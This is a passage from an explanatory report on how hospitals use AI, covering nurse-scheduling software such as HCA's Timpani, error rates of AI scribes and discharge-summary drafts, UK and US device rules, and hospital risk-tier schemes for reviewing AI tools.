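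Klang and colleagues then asked the models to write a short computer program for the filtering task, and ran the program on the table. GPT-4o and the two Qwen models were now almost perfect, though this test used only 50 tables per model and didn't include simple counting. The other models did badly, mostly because their output was in the wrong format, as happened 98% of the time with Llama-3.3-70B, or because the program wouldn't run. These failures are safer than a miscount, because a manager notices when a program doesn't run, but an answer of 17 looks believable even when the right answer is 19.

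The study used a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, and companies have released far more capable models since then, so a hospital shouldn't expect these percentages from a current product. Having the model write a query still makes sense, because the hospital can keep the query and an analyst can check later what the model counted. A hospital can also test any new model without much work by asking it a few hundred questions that an analyst has already answered.

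### How HCA's software builds a rota

HCA Healthcare, which has 186 hospitals, uses software called Timpani to schedule its nurses. HCA developed it with the data company Palantir, partly to ease staff shortages and retain nurses, according to *How HCA Healthcare, Palantir use data to generate nurses' schedules* in Becker's Hospital Review. It started at nine sites in 2023. By November 2026, more than 130 HCA hospitals were using it, according to company figures in El Financiero's *IA 'esclaviza' a enfermeras en Estados Unidos* (2026).

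HCA Healthcare's *Innovative Nurse Scheduling Solutions Transforming Patient Care* (2025) describes software that takes thousands of inputs, including nurses' preferences and skills and the hospital's scheduling rules. It then searches millions of possible schedules for the best one for the unit. HCA wants each shift to have a suitable mix of experience and professional licences, which could benefit patients because five newly qualified nurses are not equivalent to five experienced ones.

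Which schedule is "best" depends on how the software weighs competing aims. These programs usually give each fault in a schedule a penalty and choose the schedule with the lowest total. Suppose an intensive care unit needs six nurses on Saturday night, but only five are free unless the software refuses someone's request for the day off. If a refused request carries a penalty of 20 points and a missing nurse carries 100, the software refuses the request. If the penalties are reversed, the nurse gets the day off and the unit is one short. HCA hasn't explained in its article how Timpani makes this choice. Whoever sets the penalties is making a decision about patient safety, even if the setting looks like a technical detail.

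### What nurses say about it

Wells and Park (2026) give a much less favourable account in *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report for the AI Now Institute. They open with Susan, a fictional nurse whose story combines real nurses' experiences. She has to work a shift she had asked not to work, and spends a week looking for someone who can override the scheduling software without finding anyone.

The study behind the report is small. It consisted of eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses in six states and a workshop for about 60 nurses, according to the Chinese financial news service Gelonghui (格隆汇, 2026). The nurses complained that Timpani had scheduled six shifts in a row, ignored requests for time off and once left an intensive care unit badly understaffed.

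Everyone who took part belonged to National Nurses United, a union that opposes AI more strongly than most American unions do, according to Tech Policy Press' *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals*. The AI Now Institute isn't neutral either, and its *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* calls its health research "action-oriented". Wells and Park acknowledge that they can't tell how common these experiences are or compare types of hospital.

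HCA replied that the opinions of 16 union members are no measure of the software, and that the software has saved nurse managers a great deal of time. Sixteen opinions can't show how often units are understaffed. But a safety investigator can take a report of an understaffed intensive care unit seriously without a representative sample, and HCA could check the complaint against its own records of who was on duty. Saving managers' time is a benefit, but it doesn't address a complaint about too few nurses.

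HCA's most specific figure is that Timpani met 98% of nurses' requests for days off. It dates from April 2025, when the system had not yet reached 100 sites. Even at that rate, many nurses could be unhappy. If 500 nurses at a hospital each ask for two days off a month, the software refuses 20 requests every month. The figure also measures only how well the schedule suits nurses, not whether each ward had enough of them.

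The two sides also disagree about whether anyone can override the schedules. In HCA's article, Chesaney Leach, a director at one of its Tennessee hospitals, says she reassured her team that she would review the schedules herself. Susan finds nobody with the power to change them. The two accounts may each be true of different hospitals, and a manager who is allowed to change a schedule may still have no spare nurse to add to it.

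It's hard to say how much of the trouble comes from the software. HCA cites an industry-wide staff shortage, while Wells and Park argue that there is no shortage of nurses and that hospitals understaff their wards to save money. If they are right, a manager with a spreadsheet and the same budget might have produced an equally thin rota. To separate the effect of the software from that of staffing levels, HCA would have to compare Timpani's schedules with ones that managers made by hand for the same number of nurses. HCA nurses planned a protest in Tampa for 2 December 2026 to demand an end to the company's contracts with Palantir, which they believe are meant to cut staff, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026).

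### From the rota to the patient

Suppose a forecast predicts 20 patients on a ward, and the scheduling software assigns four nurses, one for every five patients. If 24 patients arrive, each nurse has six. If one nurse then calls in sick, the other three have eight each. They will probably still give the urgent medicines, but they may be late to check a patient's blood pressure or have no time to help someone to the toilet. Researchers call these delays and omissions missed care. A late check can mean that nobody notices a patient getting worse, and a patient who goes to the toilet alone may fall.

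The number of nurses per patient is an incomplete measure of staffing, because a ward can have the right number while one nurse is working a sixth shift in a row.

Linda Aiken and colleagues published the best-known study of staffing and deaths in 2002, using data from 168 hospitals in Pennsylvania. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds that a surgical patient would die within 30 days. Jane Ball and colleagues (2018) found the same 7% increase in 300 hospitals in nine European countries, and missed nursing care appeared to explain part of the association. But hospitals that employ more nurses may also have better surgons and equipment, so comparisons between hospitals can't prove that having more nurses reduced deaths.

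In *Nurse Staffing and Inpatient Hospital Mortality* (2011), Jack Needleman and colleagues largely avoided this problem by comparing patients within one large US hospital. Across nearly 198,000 admissions, a patient's risk of death rose by about 2% for each shift on which the ward's nursing time was at least eight hours below target. It rose by about 4% for each shift with unusually many admissions, transfers and discharges, which a simple count of occupied beds would miss.

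The evidence closest to an experiment comes from Queensland, Australia, which set minimum numbers of nurses for some public hospitals. Matthew McHugh and colleagues (2021) compared 27 of these hospitals with 28 others. The odds of death fell by 11% in the hospitals with the new minimums and didn't fall in the rest. The state didn't choose the hospitals at random, but all of these findings would be hard to explain if staffing didn't affect survival.

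These studies did not cover scheduling software, but their results show how much harm a bad scheduler could do without anyone noticing. Suppose that 2% of patients in a group of 100 hospitals die, and that new software exposes 100,000 patients a year to one extra short shift each. If Needleman's 2% increase is causal and applies to these patients, their risk of death rises from 2% to 2.04%. That means 40 more deaths a year, or less than one per hospital every two years. Hospitals would not see the increase in their own figures, and doctors would not connect individual deaths with the rota.

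### When the software sets staffing by default

Cleveland Clinic also uses Palantir software for nurse staffing, but to help managers forecast how many staff they will need. The software brings together information that managers used to collect by phone and from several computer systems. The clinic considers the result quicker and more accurate, though this is its own assessment. If the forecast is wrong, a manager who knows the ward can disregard it.

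When software generates the rota, nurses work that schedule unless someone changes it. To change it, a manager has to notice the fault, have the authority to correct it and find another nurse, perhaps at six in the evening. Automation bias makes the manager less likely to notice the fault, and finding another nurse may be impossible. A forecast can have the same effect if the hospital ties each ward's staffing budget to it, because a manager who disagrees with the forecast still can't pay for another nurse.

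Hospitals can also decide how many nurses a ward gets by using software that scores patients' acuity, meaning how much nursing care they need. In a survey for National Nurses United's *Risky Business*, about half of the nurses said their hospitals used algorithms to measure acuity. About two-thirds said the computer's score didn't match their own assessment, and 29% said they couldn't override it. The union campaigns against this technology, so the true shares may be lower. Even so, a hospital can easily find out whether its nurses can correct a score, and there is little excuse for software that doesn't let them.

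Testing whether a scheduler saves time is therefore not enough if it sets staffing by default. The hospital should also fix some limits that the software can't break, such as a maximum number of consecutive shifts and a minimum number of nurses in intensive care. California law already requires at least one nurse for every two intensive-care patients. Someone on every shift should have authority to override the schedule, and the hospital should record every override request, including those it refuses. If managers on one ward override the software every week, its settings are probably wrong for that ward.

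The hospital should also compare the number of nurses who worked each shift with the number the patients needed, and track missed care, falls and deaths. HCA is large enough to detect a small change in deaths. Because it introduced Timpani in waves, it could compare early and late adopters, as was done at Hartford. The records for such a study should still exist.

The comparison would have to continue as the software changes. HCA has considered using Timpani to identify "outstanding colleagues", such as nurses who pick up extra shifts. Recognition alone is harmless enough, but if the software began to allocate shifts according to that record, it would be used to evaluate workers as well as schedule them, which the EU AI Act would probably treat as high-risk. A nurse might then accept a sixth shift in a row to protect a good record, and the rota would show that the ward was fully staffed but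 not that the nurse had felt pressure to accept the shift.

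## AI-written notes and discharge summaries

A mistake in a medical record can affect a patient's treatment for years, much longer than a mistake in a nursing rota, which affects one shift. Hospitals buy ambient scribes, AI tools that listen to consultations and write notes, mainly to save doctors from typing. The notes become part of the record that later doctors use to decide what to prescribe. Scribes are already common in US hospitals, and according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*, about 40% of general practitioners (GPs) in the UK have said they used one.

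### How a scribe turns a conversation into a note

NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes what these products can do. A typical one works in five steps:

1. The doctor tells the patient about the scribe and starts it, and a microphone records the conversation.
2. Speech-recognition software turns the recording into a transcript, often labelling who spoke.
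3. A large language model condenses the transcript into a draft note, usually following a template with headings such as history, examination and plan. It may also suggest clinical codes.
4. The doctor reads, corrects and approves the draft.
5. The software files the note in the EHR, where it may also update the patient's lists of medicines and problems.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of errors made by three commercial scribes. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note listed cetirizine, an antihistamine, instead of Cetraben, a skin cream. Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. The third often left out the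 diagnosis the doctor had given the patient. It did so with both of its templates, which suggests a fault in how the product structures its notes.

If the doctor misses such an error, the next doctor, a pharmacist or a billing clerk may rely on it. An omission can also cause errors in the hospital's predictive models. For example, a missing dementia diagnosis could make the Ontario forecast of delayed discharges less accurate.

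### How software drafts a discharge summary

A discharge summary tells the patient's GP what happened in hospital, what treatment the patient had and what follow-up is due. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, by Carenzo, Goldsmith and colleagues, describes software that drafted these summaries from the records of a London hospital group. The software collected the notes from one hospital stay, put them in order, and left out some nursing notes and other entries that doctors considered less useful. If the text was too long for the language model, the software split it into five overlapping parts and had the model remove repetition from each. The model then used the combined text and a template to write a clinical summary and a follow-up plan.

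An omission can therefore happen before the model starts writing. If only a nurse's note says that the patient can't climb the stairs at home, and the software doesn't give the model that note, the model can't include that fact. The model may also repeat an old mistake from the record, including one that a scribe made.

The GP who receives a discharge summary wasn't at the hospital and often has little other information. Clinical Services Journal's *Investigation finds patients suffer harm as electronic communications fail* describes cases in which hospitals sent summaries before care had finished, so the information was out of date. A fair test of AI drafts compares them with the summaries that hospitals send now, which are often poor.

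### How often the drafts are wrong

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, 2026) provides the best evidence from real consultations. At UC Davis, 31 volunteer doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts. Of the rated drafts, 18% left out something the doctor would have included, and 11.5% contained invented information. Most errors were minor, but 19 drafts (5.3%) had one that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, and another omitted a CT scan that the doctor had discussed.

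Fox and colleagues used a stricter method on recorded and scripted consultations, none of them with live patients. They ran 142 consultations through three scribes and used AI models to look for errors in the 565 notes. Two other AI reviews then tried to refute each suspected error, and a third model settled disagreements. At least one error remained in 31.3% of the notes after this review. The scribes had no access to patient records, which in a hospital might have supplied some of the names and dates they invented. Without the invented names and dates, the figure was 24.8%.

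A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 errors in a random sample, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in another. But both clinicians also thought that every error they saw from those the AI reviewers had rejected was genuine, so the AI reviewers had probably been too strict about what counted as an error. When Fox and colleagues gave an AI reviewer more lenient instructions, the share of suspected errors it confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79%. Depending on the standard used, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained an error. A hospital can therefore learn little from a vendor's error rate unless it knows how the vendor counted errors.

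People make mistakes in notes too. HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human-Generated Visit Notes* (2026) describes a comparison of 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers on five standard cases. Raters who didn't know who or what had written each note gave the AI notes lower scores.

Two blinded studies comparing AI discharge summaries with those written by doctors had conflicting results. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 senior doctors reviewed both kinds of summary for the same 100 stays at a San Francisco hospital. The AI summaries averaged 2.91 errors each, compared with 1.82 for the doctor-written ones. The potential for harm was low for both but higher for the AI summaries (0.84 against 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 7). Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* describes a larger study of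 1,294 stays, half with an AI summary and half with the original. Twelve doctors would have approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the originals, and rated the AI summaries as more accurate.

The quality of the human summaries may explain part of this disagreement, since the London reviewers weren't satisfied with 30% of them. An AI draft can be better than the existing summaries at one hospital and worse than those at another, so each hospital needs to know how good its own summaries are before it buys a tool.

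A 2025 pilot at Stanford tested a newer model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in daily use. Eleven doctors on a 24-bed unit received a draft discharge summary for each patient every morning. Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) reports that feedback on 100 drafts identified omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and invented details in 2%. A doctor judged one draft likely to cause moderate harm because it mentioned a switch to antibiotic tablets but not that the patient had already finished the course. Independent reviewers later decided it posed no risk.

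AI-drafted replies to patients' messages carry similar dangers. In a 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, 7.1% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm if a doctor sent them unedited, though that figure is too old to describe current products. Nobody at Stanford rated a discharge draft as likely to cause severe harm, but summarising a record is a different task from advising a patient. The Stanford results suggest that invented details may be becoming rarer in discharge drafts, while omissions remain common.

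### How much time doctors save

The time savings are smaller than many doctors think. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors to one of two scribes or to usual practice. Doctors who used one of the scribes, Nabla, spent nearly 10% less time on documentation than the control group, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. At Stanford, doctors believed they saved more than ten minutes per discharge summary, but according to computer logs, they saved three minutes at most.

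The Stanford researchers think correcting a draft feels easier than writing from nothing. This is a real benefit, since the doctors also reported less burnout. It also means a hospital shouldn't use doctors' own estimates of time saved to decide how many more patients they can see.

### When a scribe counts as a medical device

The UK changed its position in 2026. Under earlier guidance, software that summarised consultations for the patient's electronic record was a medical device, as Burges Salmon's *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare* explains. In October 2025 the NHS said suppliers would need Class I device status to join its national register of scribes. Class I is the lowest-risk class and generally doesn't require an outside body to certify the product.

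On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, published the MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026). Software that only transcribes, summarises or drafts letters and discharge summaries for a clinician to check is not a device. This brings the UK close to the US position on documentation software. The two countries differ more when a scribe starts to give advice. The US column below applies the rules on administrative software and the FDA's decision-support guidance, since the FDA hasn't ruled on each case:

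| What the scribe does | UK since July 2026 | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a note or discharge summary for review | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Suggests codes for conditions named in the conversation | Not a device | Probably not a device |
| Suggests a diagnosis or treatment for review | Device | May avoid device status if it meets the four conditions on clinical advice |
| Orders tests without a clinician's approval | Device | Probably a device |

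Marketing can also affect whether a scribe counts as a medical device. The MHRA gives an example of two scribes that work identically, but one is a device because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer doesn't change this if the maker advertises a medical use elsewhere.

In *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision*, the Royal College of Physicians objects that a summary is never purely clerical, because the software decides what is important enough to include. The college also fears that doctors and hospitals will take more of the blame for errors. The first point is hard to dispute, given how often scribes leave things out. But Class I status wouldn't have guaranteed an independent test of accuracy either. The greater loss is that, unlike device makers, makers of scribes that aren't classed as devices have no duty under device law to monitor their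 products after sale and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

In England, NHS safety standards still apply whether or not a product is a device. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) tells hospital boards to make sure that users review the output and know how to report incidents. But *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, from the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), describes signs that hospitals can't yet reliably recognise and report AI-related incidents. HSSIB, which investigates patient safety in England, has opened an inquiry into scribes and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

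### Does the doctor's review catch the errors?

The UK exemption assumes that a clinician will check each draft. California makes a similar assumption when it waives the AI notice on messages a professional has reviewed. Researchers have measured how good the drafts are much more often than how well clinicians check them.

At UC Davis, the scribe's vendor supplied editing figures for 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Some of those notes probably needed no changes, as doctors had no concerns about two-thirds of the drafts they rated. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another, so they probably did not all check equally carefully. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a potentially serious error. Taylor did not measure how many of these errors remained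 in the signed notes.

Editing an AI draft can remove useful information. In a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, six doctors wrote notes for 50 patient cases with and without AI drafts. The edited drafts were better than the notes doctors wrote alone, but they scored lower for completeness than the unedited drafts (4.23 against 4.34 out of 5), according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. The difference is small, and the reviewers may have given the unedited drafts credit for unnecessary detail. Still, a hospital can't assume that every edit improves a draft.

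Omissions are harder to catch than inventions because nothing on the screen looks wrong. To notice that a note leaves out a patient's weight loss, the doctor has to remember the patient mentioning it. Doctors at UC Davis typically rated their drafts about four hours after the visit, when they might have seen a dozen other people. With discharge summaries, the doctor who signs may never have known the missing fact. April Liang, one of the Stanford doctors, said one draft drew her team's attention to a patient's anaemia. She found the drafts especially useful for patients with long stays whom she met shortly before discharge, but she would also be least able to spot omissions for those patients without reading the whole record.

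Even careful review lets many errors through when the volume is high. Suppose 100 doctors each review 20 AI-drafted notes a day, and 5% of the drafts contain a serious error. That makes 100 serious errors a day. If the doctors catch 90% of them, ten still enter the record every day, or about 2,500 in a year of 250 working days. Each doctor would miss only one every two weeks and might reasonably feel the system was working.

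Better software would reduce errors, but automation bias could offset some of the gain. A doctor who has read 200 good drafts in a row may only glance at the next one. Time pressure adds to the problem. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* describes a study in which doctors using AI scribes saw half a patient more per week. Rebecca Andrews, a physician interviewed for TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*, said the time saved on writing now goes into reviewing. If so, a manager who expects much larger savings is in effect asking doctors to check less.

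### Effects on billing

US doctors bill for office visits by complexity, and a level 4 visit pays more than a level 3. An AI scribe that records more of what happened can therefore raise the bill. *Selecting, Scaling, and Measuring the Value of Ambient AI* (Frost, 2026) compared the billing of 23 clinicians at McLeod Health, a hospital group in the Carolinas, before and after they began using one. The share of established patients' visits billed at level 4 rose from 60.9% to 64.7%, and Frost estimated that the coding changes were worth $379 per clinician per month. For 1,000 clinicians, that would be about $4.5 million a year. The study had no control group, and the increase in level 4 visits was borderline statistically significant, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

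Higher bills are fair if doctors used to leave out work they had done, but not if the scribe records work that nobody did. In one consultation in the audit by Fox and colleagues, the doctor asked whether a previous doctor had explained the risks of aspirin, but the note recorded that the patient had received this advice during the visit. An auditor who compared the bill only with the note would find nothing wrong, because both would contain the same error.

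McLeod's purchase also shows how a scribe's other features can outweigh the quality of its notes. A panel scored the notes without knowing which vendor had produced them, giving one vendor 57 points and another 44. The hospital group chose the vendor with 44, partly for features beyond note-taking, such as help with billing and coding. The doctors who saw demonstrations of both products also strongly preferred it. The choice may have been reasonable, but it is a reason to check the notes more carefully after launch.

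### Checking notes against recordings

To find out whether doctors catch the AI's errors, a hospital needs to compare the recording, the AI's draft and the signed note from the same consultation. The draft shows how many errors the scribe makes, and the signed note shows how many the doctor leaves uncorrected. A random sample of 300 signed notes would measure a 5% rate of serious errors to within about 2.5 percentage points. The hospital should also sample extra telephone consultations and extra consultations involving interpreters or patients whose speech the software may misunderstand. NHS England warns that accents, dialects and speech disorders can reduce accuracy.

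Listening to 300 consultations of 15 minutes each would take 75 hours. An AI reviewer could save time by picking out suspicious passages for a clinician to check, provided that the hospital keeps the AI reviewer's instructions the same from one audit to the next. The transcript may contain the mistake, so the hospital has to keep the recordings until the audit is finished. It also has to tell patients that it keeps them, and delete them afterwards. For billing, auditors should also compare a sample of charges with the recordings.

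Discharge summaries have no recording to be checked against, so reviewers should compare a sample with the full record, including the nursing notes and the list of medicines. GPs and pharmacists also need an easy way to report errors, since they may be the first to notice that a medicine is missing. Patients can help if they can read their notes, but someone who has just left hospital shouldn't be the main safeguard. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* quotes a watchdog's warning that errors may persist if patients don't catch them. Labelling each note as AI-drafted would let the hospital trace an error back to the scribe.

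Hospitals should not let these tools file notes, send clinical messages or order tests without a clinician's approval. Doctors should confirm allergies, medicines, doses and examination findings separately, because a mistake in any of these can quickly lead to the wrong treatment. If the recording is unclear, the software should leave a visible gap instead of guessing. Managers should look at a few notes from any doctor who almost never edits a draft, though that doctor may have simpler patients or better drafts.

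The hospital should repeat the audit whenever the vendor changes the underlying model. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version number for any of the three scribes they tested, so a hospital may not know that its scribe has changed unless the contract requires the vendor to say so.

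## How hospitals sort tools into risk tiers

Few hospitals have enough staff to audit every tool as closely as an AI scribe needs, so many sort tools into risk tiers and save their closest reviews for the top tier. Some hospitals sort mainly by label, placing clinical tools above operational ones. Others sort by how a tool's errors could affect patients, which can put a nurse-scheduling tool in the same tier as a sepsis alert.

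### From inventory to retirement

A hospital can't review a tool it doesn't know about, so the first step is an inventory. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, by Parker, Economou and Silcox, draws on the experience of six US health systems that had recently set up AI governance. It reports that California's attorney general began writing to hospital chiefs in September 2022 to ask for a list of the commercial tools they used in decisions about care, operations and payment. Hospitals without a central list could not easily answer.

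Inventories are seldom complete. Some tools arrive inside products the hospital already owns, as Epic's sepsis model does, and Parker and colleagues found it can be hard to tell when a vendor has added AI to existing software. Staff also bring in tools without asking. A survey by Imprivata, which sells software that controls access to hospital systems, found that 72% of healthcare organizations run unapproved AI (Pennic, 2026, *Imprivata Report Reveals 72% of Healthcare Organizations Run Unapproved AI*). The company benefits from a high figure, but even half that rate would mean many tools that no committee has seen.

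A department that wants a new tool usually fills in an intake form. The Kansas Health Institute (KHI), a nonpartisan research organisation, published a template AI policy for hospitals in August 2026, with a guide to completing it. Under KHI's *Companion to the AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), the department states the tool's purpose, the data it uses, a proposed risk tier and, for high-risk tools, the evidence of clinical validation. Valley Health System in New Jersey also sends vendors a questionnaire about model design, bias, retraining and invented output, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How do hospitals define ‘safe to deploy’ for AI?*

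Reviewers then confirm the tier and ask for evidence appropriate to it. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy, describes how Bryan Health in Nebraska does this. A workgroup first decides whether a proposal needs full review. If it does, five groups (clinical, IT and security, legal, quality, and data analytics) each complete a 12-question assessment, for a total of 60 questions before launch.

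Parker and colleagues found that a tool's approver could be the manager paying for it, a committee or senior executives. A manager who expects a tool to save money isn't the best judge of its risks, and Joyce and colleagues advise against having the same people run and oversee a launch. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *AI Governance* recommends explicit thresholds for deciding whether to go ahead.

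After launch, named people monitor the tool until the hospital retires it. Under KHI's template, the chief medical officer must authorise the retirement of a high-risk tool in writing and can suspend a dangerous one immediately. The hospital must also disconnect the tool from other systems and decide what happens to the patient data it holds. Joyce and colleagues add that the hospital needs a plan for doing the work without the tool. Hospitals can easily overlook this when staff have not done the work, such as forecasting beds, by hand for years.

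Hospitals also drop tools for reasons unrelated to safety. Bruce (2026) reports in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* that technology chiefs were abandoning products that patients ignored or that Epic had made redundant. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio kept its service-desk chatbot but had to relaunch it because the option to leave it didn't work, according to *The AI tools that health systems retired in ‘25* (Becker's Hospital Review).

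### Duke Health's checkpoints

Duke Health has one of the best-known review processes. Its name, ABCDS Oversight, is short for "algorithm-based clinical decision support". *Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* describes four phases, with checkpoints along the way:

1. Developers test the model on past patients.
2. They run it silently on current patients.
3. Clinicians begin to use it while Duke evaluates whether it helps.
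4. The model goes into general use, and monitoring continues.

A model that fails a checkpoint goes no further. Duke was overseeing 52 models this way when it published its account in 2022, according to *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*.

The order of the phases is the best feature of the process. The silent phase comes before staff depend on the model, so a weak model can fail without affecting a patient.

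Duke's monitoring may be less thorough. *AEGIS*, a paper that proposes an automated monitoring system, classifies Duke's approach as periodic human review with no specified method for detecting drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as patients or records change. The paper was comparing Duke's process with its own system, and Duke has since added the incident tracking described below. A larger limitation for operational tools is that Duke designed ABCDS Oversight for clinical algorithms, so a model that schedules nurses wouldn't have to pass its checkpoints.

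### The international grid for medical software

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a grid for medical software in 2014. It places software in one of four categories, from I (lowest risk) to IV (highest), according to how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output carries:

| Patient's condition | Output treats or diagnoses | Output drives the next step in care | Output informs care |
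|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV | III | II |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Not serious | II | I | I |

A sepsis alert belongs in category III because sepsis is critical and the alert prompts a nurse to examine the patient. If the software started antibiotics by itself, it would move to category IV. Software that gives a doctor background information about mild acne would be in category I, even though it is also a clinical tool.

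The grid applies only to software with a medical purpose, so it doesn't cover bed forecasts or nursing rotas. A hospital can still adapt its two questions to these tools by asking how badly a patient could be hurt, instead of how ill the patient is, and how far the output determines what staff do. A bed forecast that a manager can ignore would score low on the second question. A rota that takes effect unless someone changes it would score high on both.

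### How three schemes treat the same tools

Parkview Health in Indiana sorts AI tools into high, medium and low risk levels. Mark Mabus, its chief medical information officer, told Becker's Hospital Review that systems influencing diagnosis or treatment go through rigorous rounds of validation, while lower-risk tools such as scheduling assistants get "lighter but still structured review". Hospitals usually check clinical tools more closely, and Parkview's review of scheduling tools is a useful addition.

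KHI's template also has three levels. Tier A covers direct patient care, clinical decisions, any processing of identifiable health information, and anything that affects patient safety or legal rights. Tier B covers core operations, where outputs "shape decisions but do not directly affect patient care". Tier C is for harmless tasks such as drafting a meeting agenda. A separate scale rates each tool's data security, and only tools at the most secure level may be used for Tier A work. A doctor's personal chatbot account, even a paid one, is suitable only for Tier C.

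In September 2025, the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and AI companies, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance applies to clinical, administrative and operational tools, and has seven parts, on governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and training. Under the guidance, a hospital should decide how often to check a tool by considering how close it is to decisions about care and what could go wrong if it performs badly. The guidance's rule of thumb is to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often, and those that "simply help with administrative or documentation tasks" periodically.

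The schemes disagree about several common tools:

| Tool | International grid | KHI's template | Joint Commission and CHAI's rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis alert | Category III | Tier A | More frequent checks |
| AI scribe | Usually outside | Tier A | Periodic checks |
| Prior authorisation software | Outside | Tier A | Periodic checks |
| Appointment scheduling | Outside | Tier B | Periodic checks |
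| Nurse scheduling | Outside | Tier B | Periodic checks |

KHI's more cautious placement of scribes and prior authorisation is better, given how often scribes leave things out. But KHI's Tier B is wrong for nurse scheduling, because understaffed shifts endanger patients. A committee would notice this danger by asking Joint Commission and CHAI's question about what could go wrong, but not by applying their rule of thumb, which a busy committee is more likely to remember.

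KHI's definitions also conflict with its examples. A model that predicts no-shows uses patients' past visits, which are identifiable health information, so it belongs in Tier A under KHI's definitions. But KHI gives patient scheduling as an example of Tier B. KHI tells hospitals to choose the higher tier when in doubt. A hospital that followed this advice strictly could put nearly every useful tool in Tier A, and the tiers would no longer help reviewers decide where to start.

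CHAI has since moved closer to sorting tools by consequence. *Coalition for Health AI Releases Version 3 of its Risk Categorization Tool* (2026) describes a pre-purchase questionnaire that rates a tool as low, medium or high risk on a series of factors. Members tested it on scheduling software and AI scribes. The factors fall under two headings, patient safety and technology, so fair access to care has no heading of its own. CHAI is still working on how to reduce the risks a hospital finds.

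### One standard for clinical and administrative tools

ANSI/HSI 2800:2025, written by the Healthcare Standards Institute (HSI), became an American National Standard on 17 December 2025. ANSI's official summary, *Healthcare Organization Management* (2025), describes guidelines for the whole life of an AI product, from development and purchase to monitoring. In its announcement, HSI (2026) explains that the standard applies to clinical, administrative and operational work, and makes the board responsible for oversight and the chief executive accountable for carrying it out.

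Censinet, which sells risk-management software to hospitals, interprets the standard as requiring an inventory, an approval process, local validation, audit trails and rules for retiring tools. It says these requirements cover scheduling, staffing and supply chains as well as predictive tools. If Censinet is right, a hospital following the standard would have to test a bed forecast on its own data before relying on it, which many hospitals don't do now.

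Compliance is voluntary, and HSI offers certification, so it has an interest in promoting the standard. The Joint Commission's certification covers the hospital's governance and doesn't validate individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, so a certified hospital can still be using a bad model.

### Label, consequence or a common minimum

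Some hospitals give operational tools a light review so that reviewers can spend their time on tools whose errors can kill within hours. Suppose a hospital has 20 clinical tools and 40 operational ones, and a full review takes 40 hours and a light one takes four. Reviewing every tool fully would take 2,400 hours. Giving the operational tools light reviews would cut that to 960, saving 1,440 hours, or about 36 working weeks for one person. Sorting tools into clinical and operational is also easy, since a clerk can usually tell a sepsis alert from a billing program.

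The alternative is to sort tools by consequence, whether they are labeled clinical or operational. The reviewers might move five operational tools up, such as the nurse scheduler and the model that allocates case managers, and five clinical tools down, such as the acne software. The total would still be 960 hours. It would rise only if more tools moved up than down, by 36 hours for each extra tool.

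Sorting tools by their consequences is difficult because it requires judgement. The department that fills in the intake form usually wants to launch quickly, so it has a reason to understate the risk. Two committees could also put the same tool in different tiers, though they would probably agree on whether it was clinical.

A third position is that every tool should meet one minimum standard, with extra checks for the riskier ones. Its defenders can point out that nobody knows a tool's consequences until someone has looked at it. In the hospital above, if the minimum included a short local test that raised each light review from four hours to ten, total review time would rise by 25% to 1,200 hours. For many tools, reviewers would find nothing in the extra hours. A minimum can also turn into form-filling, particularly if staff copy the answers from the vendor's brochure.

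The second and third positions are compatible, because a hospital can require a few basic facts about every tool and decide how much more to ask based on how serious the tool's consequences could be.

### When a tool's use changes

Function creep is a problem for any scheme that assigns each tool a tier only once. Suppose a hospital approves a discharge forecast as a low-risk aid for its five bed managers. If doctors later start to consult the scores, or a manager uses them to compare doctors, the inventory will still list the forecast as low-risk.

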